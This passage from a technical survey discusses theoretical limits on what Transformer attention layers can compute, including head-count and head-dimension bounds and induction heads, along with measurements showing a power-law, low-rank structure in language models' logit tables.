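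Their task is to return whichever of several vectors is closest to a given one. One head whose queries and keys have the full width d_x can do this to any accuracy, by using the dot product as its score. With heads of smaller dimension d_a, one layer needs more than about

2^(d_x − (d_a + 1) · log_2(2d_x/d_a))

heads for an average squared error below a constant divided by d_x. For BERT-base's dimensions, this is about 10^141, up to a constant factor. The result holds at any precision, for approximation as well as exact computation, and for a choice between only two vectors.

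The bound covers a sum of attention heads with no nonlinear step after them. Amsel and colleagues show that adding a second, nonlinear layer can make the task feasible with polynomially many heads for short texts. They conjecture that long texts need full-dimension heads at any depth. In their experiments on in-context regression, Transformers with fewer, larger heads did significantly better than those with more, smaller heads and the same number of parameters.

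Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, find a cost in the opposite case, where a layer has too few heads. Suppose a task requires D separate features of a text, such as its largest and smallest numbers. They prove that with D heads, one layer can approximate the answer efficiently. With s < D heads of dimension d_a, the number of parameters must grow at least like (1/ε)^k as the error ε shrinks, where

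k = (N/4 − s − D + 1) / ((d_a + 1)s + 1) − 1

For the largest and smallest of 1,000 numbers, k is 61 with one head of dimension 2, but only 2.8 with one head of dimension 64. The proof includes softmax and a nonlinear feed-forward step, but it leaves out layer normalisation and limits the size of the weights.

Work on induction heads shows what can happen when a proof leaves out layer normalisation. An induction head of order k looks for earlier places in the text where the last k tokens also occurred, so that the model can predict what followed them. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, first study attention without feed-forward steps or normalisation. They assume that in all layers but the last, the attention weights depend only on position, as they roughly did in a small model they trained. Then the last layer can't form an induction head of order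 k if

(H_1 + 1)(H_2 + 1) ⋯ (H_(L−1) + 1) ≤ k − 2

where H_l is the number of heads in layer l. The product counts the paths by which a token's information can reach the last layer, since in each earlier layer it goes through one of the heads or skips them all. Each path contributes one fixed weighted sum of the tokens. To compare k tokens separately, the last layer's scores need a table of coefficients with rank close to k, and too few paths can't supply it.

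With attention alone and one head per layer, a network needs at least eight layers for k = 66. Rajaraman and colleagues show that with layer normalisation, three layers with one head each are enough for any k. Their network encodes the last k tokens in one vector by weighting them with powers of two. Because the vectors are normalised, it can check whether two of them are equal by taking their dot product. In their experiments, ordinary three-layer networks with one head per layer learned to predict sequences where each token depends on the previous eight, although the bound for attention alone rules out k ≥ 6 for networks of that size.

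The three-layer construction needs roughly k bits of precision per number, plus some that depend on the length of the text, so at k = 66 it doesn't fit into 16-bit arithmetic. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a communication bound for one layer, including its normalisation and feed-forward steps. For a layer of BERT-base's shape at 16 bits, the text must be longer than about 38,000 tokens before this bound rules out accurate predictions from the last three tokens.

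The table compares the assumptions of each method.

| Method | Network | Layers | Precision | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation rank (Levine and colleagues) | No softmax, ReLU or normalisation | Any number | Unlimited | Exact computation of functions with a higher rank |
| Communication (Sanford and colleagues) | Softmax, any feed-forward step | One | p bits | Match3, if d_a · p · H is small compared with N |
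| Split-VC dimension (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) | Softmax, ReLU | One | Unlimited | Match3 and composition at a fixed size, for long texts |
| Ehrenfeucht–Haussler rank (Barceló and colleagues) | Hard attention | One, used repeatedly | Unlimited | Following t links in fewer than t steps |
| Head dimension (Amsel and colleagues) | Attention heads only | One | Unlimited | Accurate nearest-neighbour search with few small heads |
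| Head count (Yu and colleagues) | Softmax, feed-forward step, limited weights | One | Unlimited | Efficient retrieval of D features with fewer than D heads |
| Path counting (Rajaraman and colleagues) | Attention only, early patterns fixed by position | Any number | Unlimited | Induction heads of order k with too few paths |

None of these methods gives a strong limit for a deep softmax network with realistic scores and precision.

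### The rank of real models' outputs

One can also measure what trained models do compute, rather than prove what a network could compute. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, build large tables from models' logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. Each row stands for a "history", the beginning of a text, and the columns stand for "futures", pieces of text to put after it. For each history and future, the table contains the logits for the token that comes next, shifted so that their average over the vocabulary is zero.

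In the main experiments, they took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, with histories of 50 to 200 characters. They kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future, which gives a table of about 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns. In every model, the singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th singular value proportional to i^(−a):

| Model | Exponent a |
|---|---|
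| OLMo 7B | 0.536 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.561 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.563 |
| Gemma 1B | 0.565 |
| Llama 1B | 0.573 |
| OLMo 1B before training | 0.374 |

The threshold is 1/2 because the squares of the singular values have a finite sum only if a is above 1/2. In that case, for any chosen relative error, a fixed rank is enough no matter how large the table grows, but below 1/2 the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the table. A table of independent random numbers is even further from low rank, because its singular values are all of similar size. The pattern also appears in Mamba, which isn't a Transformer, so it isn't specific to attention.

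The fixed rank can be enormous, however. If the singular values followed the power law exactly and indefinitely, a relative error of 10% would take a rank of about 10^13 for Llama's exponent and 10^27 for OLMo 7B's. The real tables are somewhat easier to approximate because their first few singular values are larger than the power law predicts. Golowich and colleagues also note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as they add histories and futures. OLMo 7B's exponent is 0.536, so a small further drop would take it below the threshold. It is therefore uncertain whether the same law holds for all possible texts, as they expect.

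The low-rank structure is still useful at the sizes Golowich and colleagues tested. If the table has approximately low rank, its rows are nearly linear combinations of one another. They used this to continue a prompt by combining OLMo 1B's logits for other histories. They queried the model on the prompt beforehand to find the right combination, but not during generation. They measured the difference from the model's true predictions by KL divergence, summed over 15 tokens. It was 2.85 with ordinary Wikipedia histories and 4.95 with histories made of randomly shuffled tokens, compared with 6.46 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model and 17.77 for the model given only the last five tokens.

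This doesn't follow from the network's width alone. A model computes its logits by multiplying a vector of d_x numbers by a fixed matrix, so a table with a single future has rank at most d_x. But each additional future can produce different vectors, so the width would still allow the rank of the full table to grow. When Golowich and colleagues chose the combination using only next-token logits, the total divergence rose from 2.85 to 10.79.

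### Why a low measured rank is compatible with a high possible rank

The logit table is close to a matricized grid tensor. Histories replace the settings of group A, futures replace the settings of group B, and pieces of real text serve as templates. The main difference is that the logit table has 50 outputs for each history-future pair instead of one, which can raise its rank but not lower it.

As with any grid, the table's rank is a lower bound on the separation rank, so a low rank on sampled text doesn't limit the rank over all texts. Suppose a model outputs 1 when the future repeats the history and 0 otherwise. Over all texts, its table has the highest possible rank. But if none of the 10,000 sampled futures repeats any of the sampled histories, every entry is 0 and the measured rank is 0.

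The experiment's sampling makes this a real concern. Golowich and colleagues took histories and futures from different text samples, so the table almost never pairs a history with its true continuation. Most entries correspond to a text that changes subject in the middle, and its two parts are probably less related than in ordinary writing. They found similar exponents for scientific papers, code and mathematics, but they paired histories and futures the same way in those tests.

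They also measured average error, but approximate separation rank requires a small error on every input. A low-rank table could be accurate for nearly all pairs but badly wrong for the few where an early detail determines the next word.

The theorems and the measurements also concern different weights. Levine and colleagues' lower bound holds for almost all weights of the simplified network, but it counts every product, however small. The trained models' singular values decline with no reported cutoff, so their exact rank may well be high too. Training affects how fast they decline, since the untrained OLMo model is below the threshold. Across checkpoints, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly.

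Golowich and colleagues prove that a model's logit tables have rank at most d at every split point exactly when a certain kind of recurrent network with d hidden numbers can reproduce the model. At each step, this network multiplies its hidden state by a matrix that depends on the token. The history affects the future only through d numbers, as in the one-layer recurrent network whose Start-End rank was at most R. These networks can copy text and represent parity with noise, so a model with low logit rank can still behave in complex ways.

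Such measurements can't test the theoretical upper bounds directly. A table with 10,000 rows has rank at most 10,000, while the lowest published bound for a simplified network of BERT-base's size is about 10^4,700.
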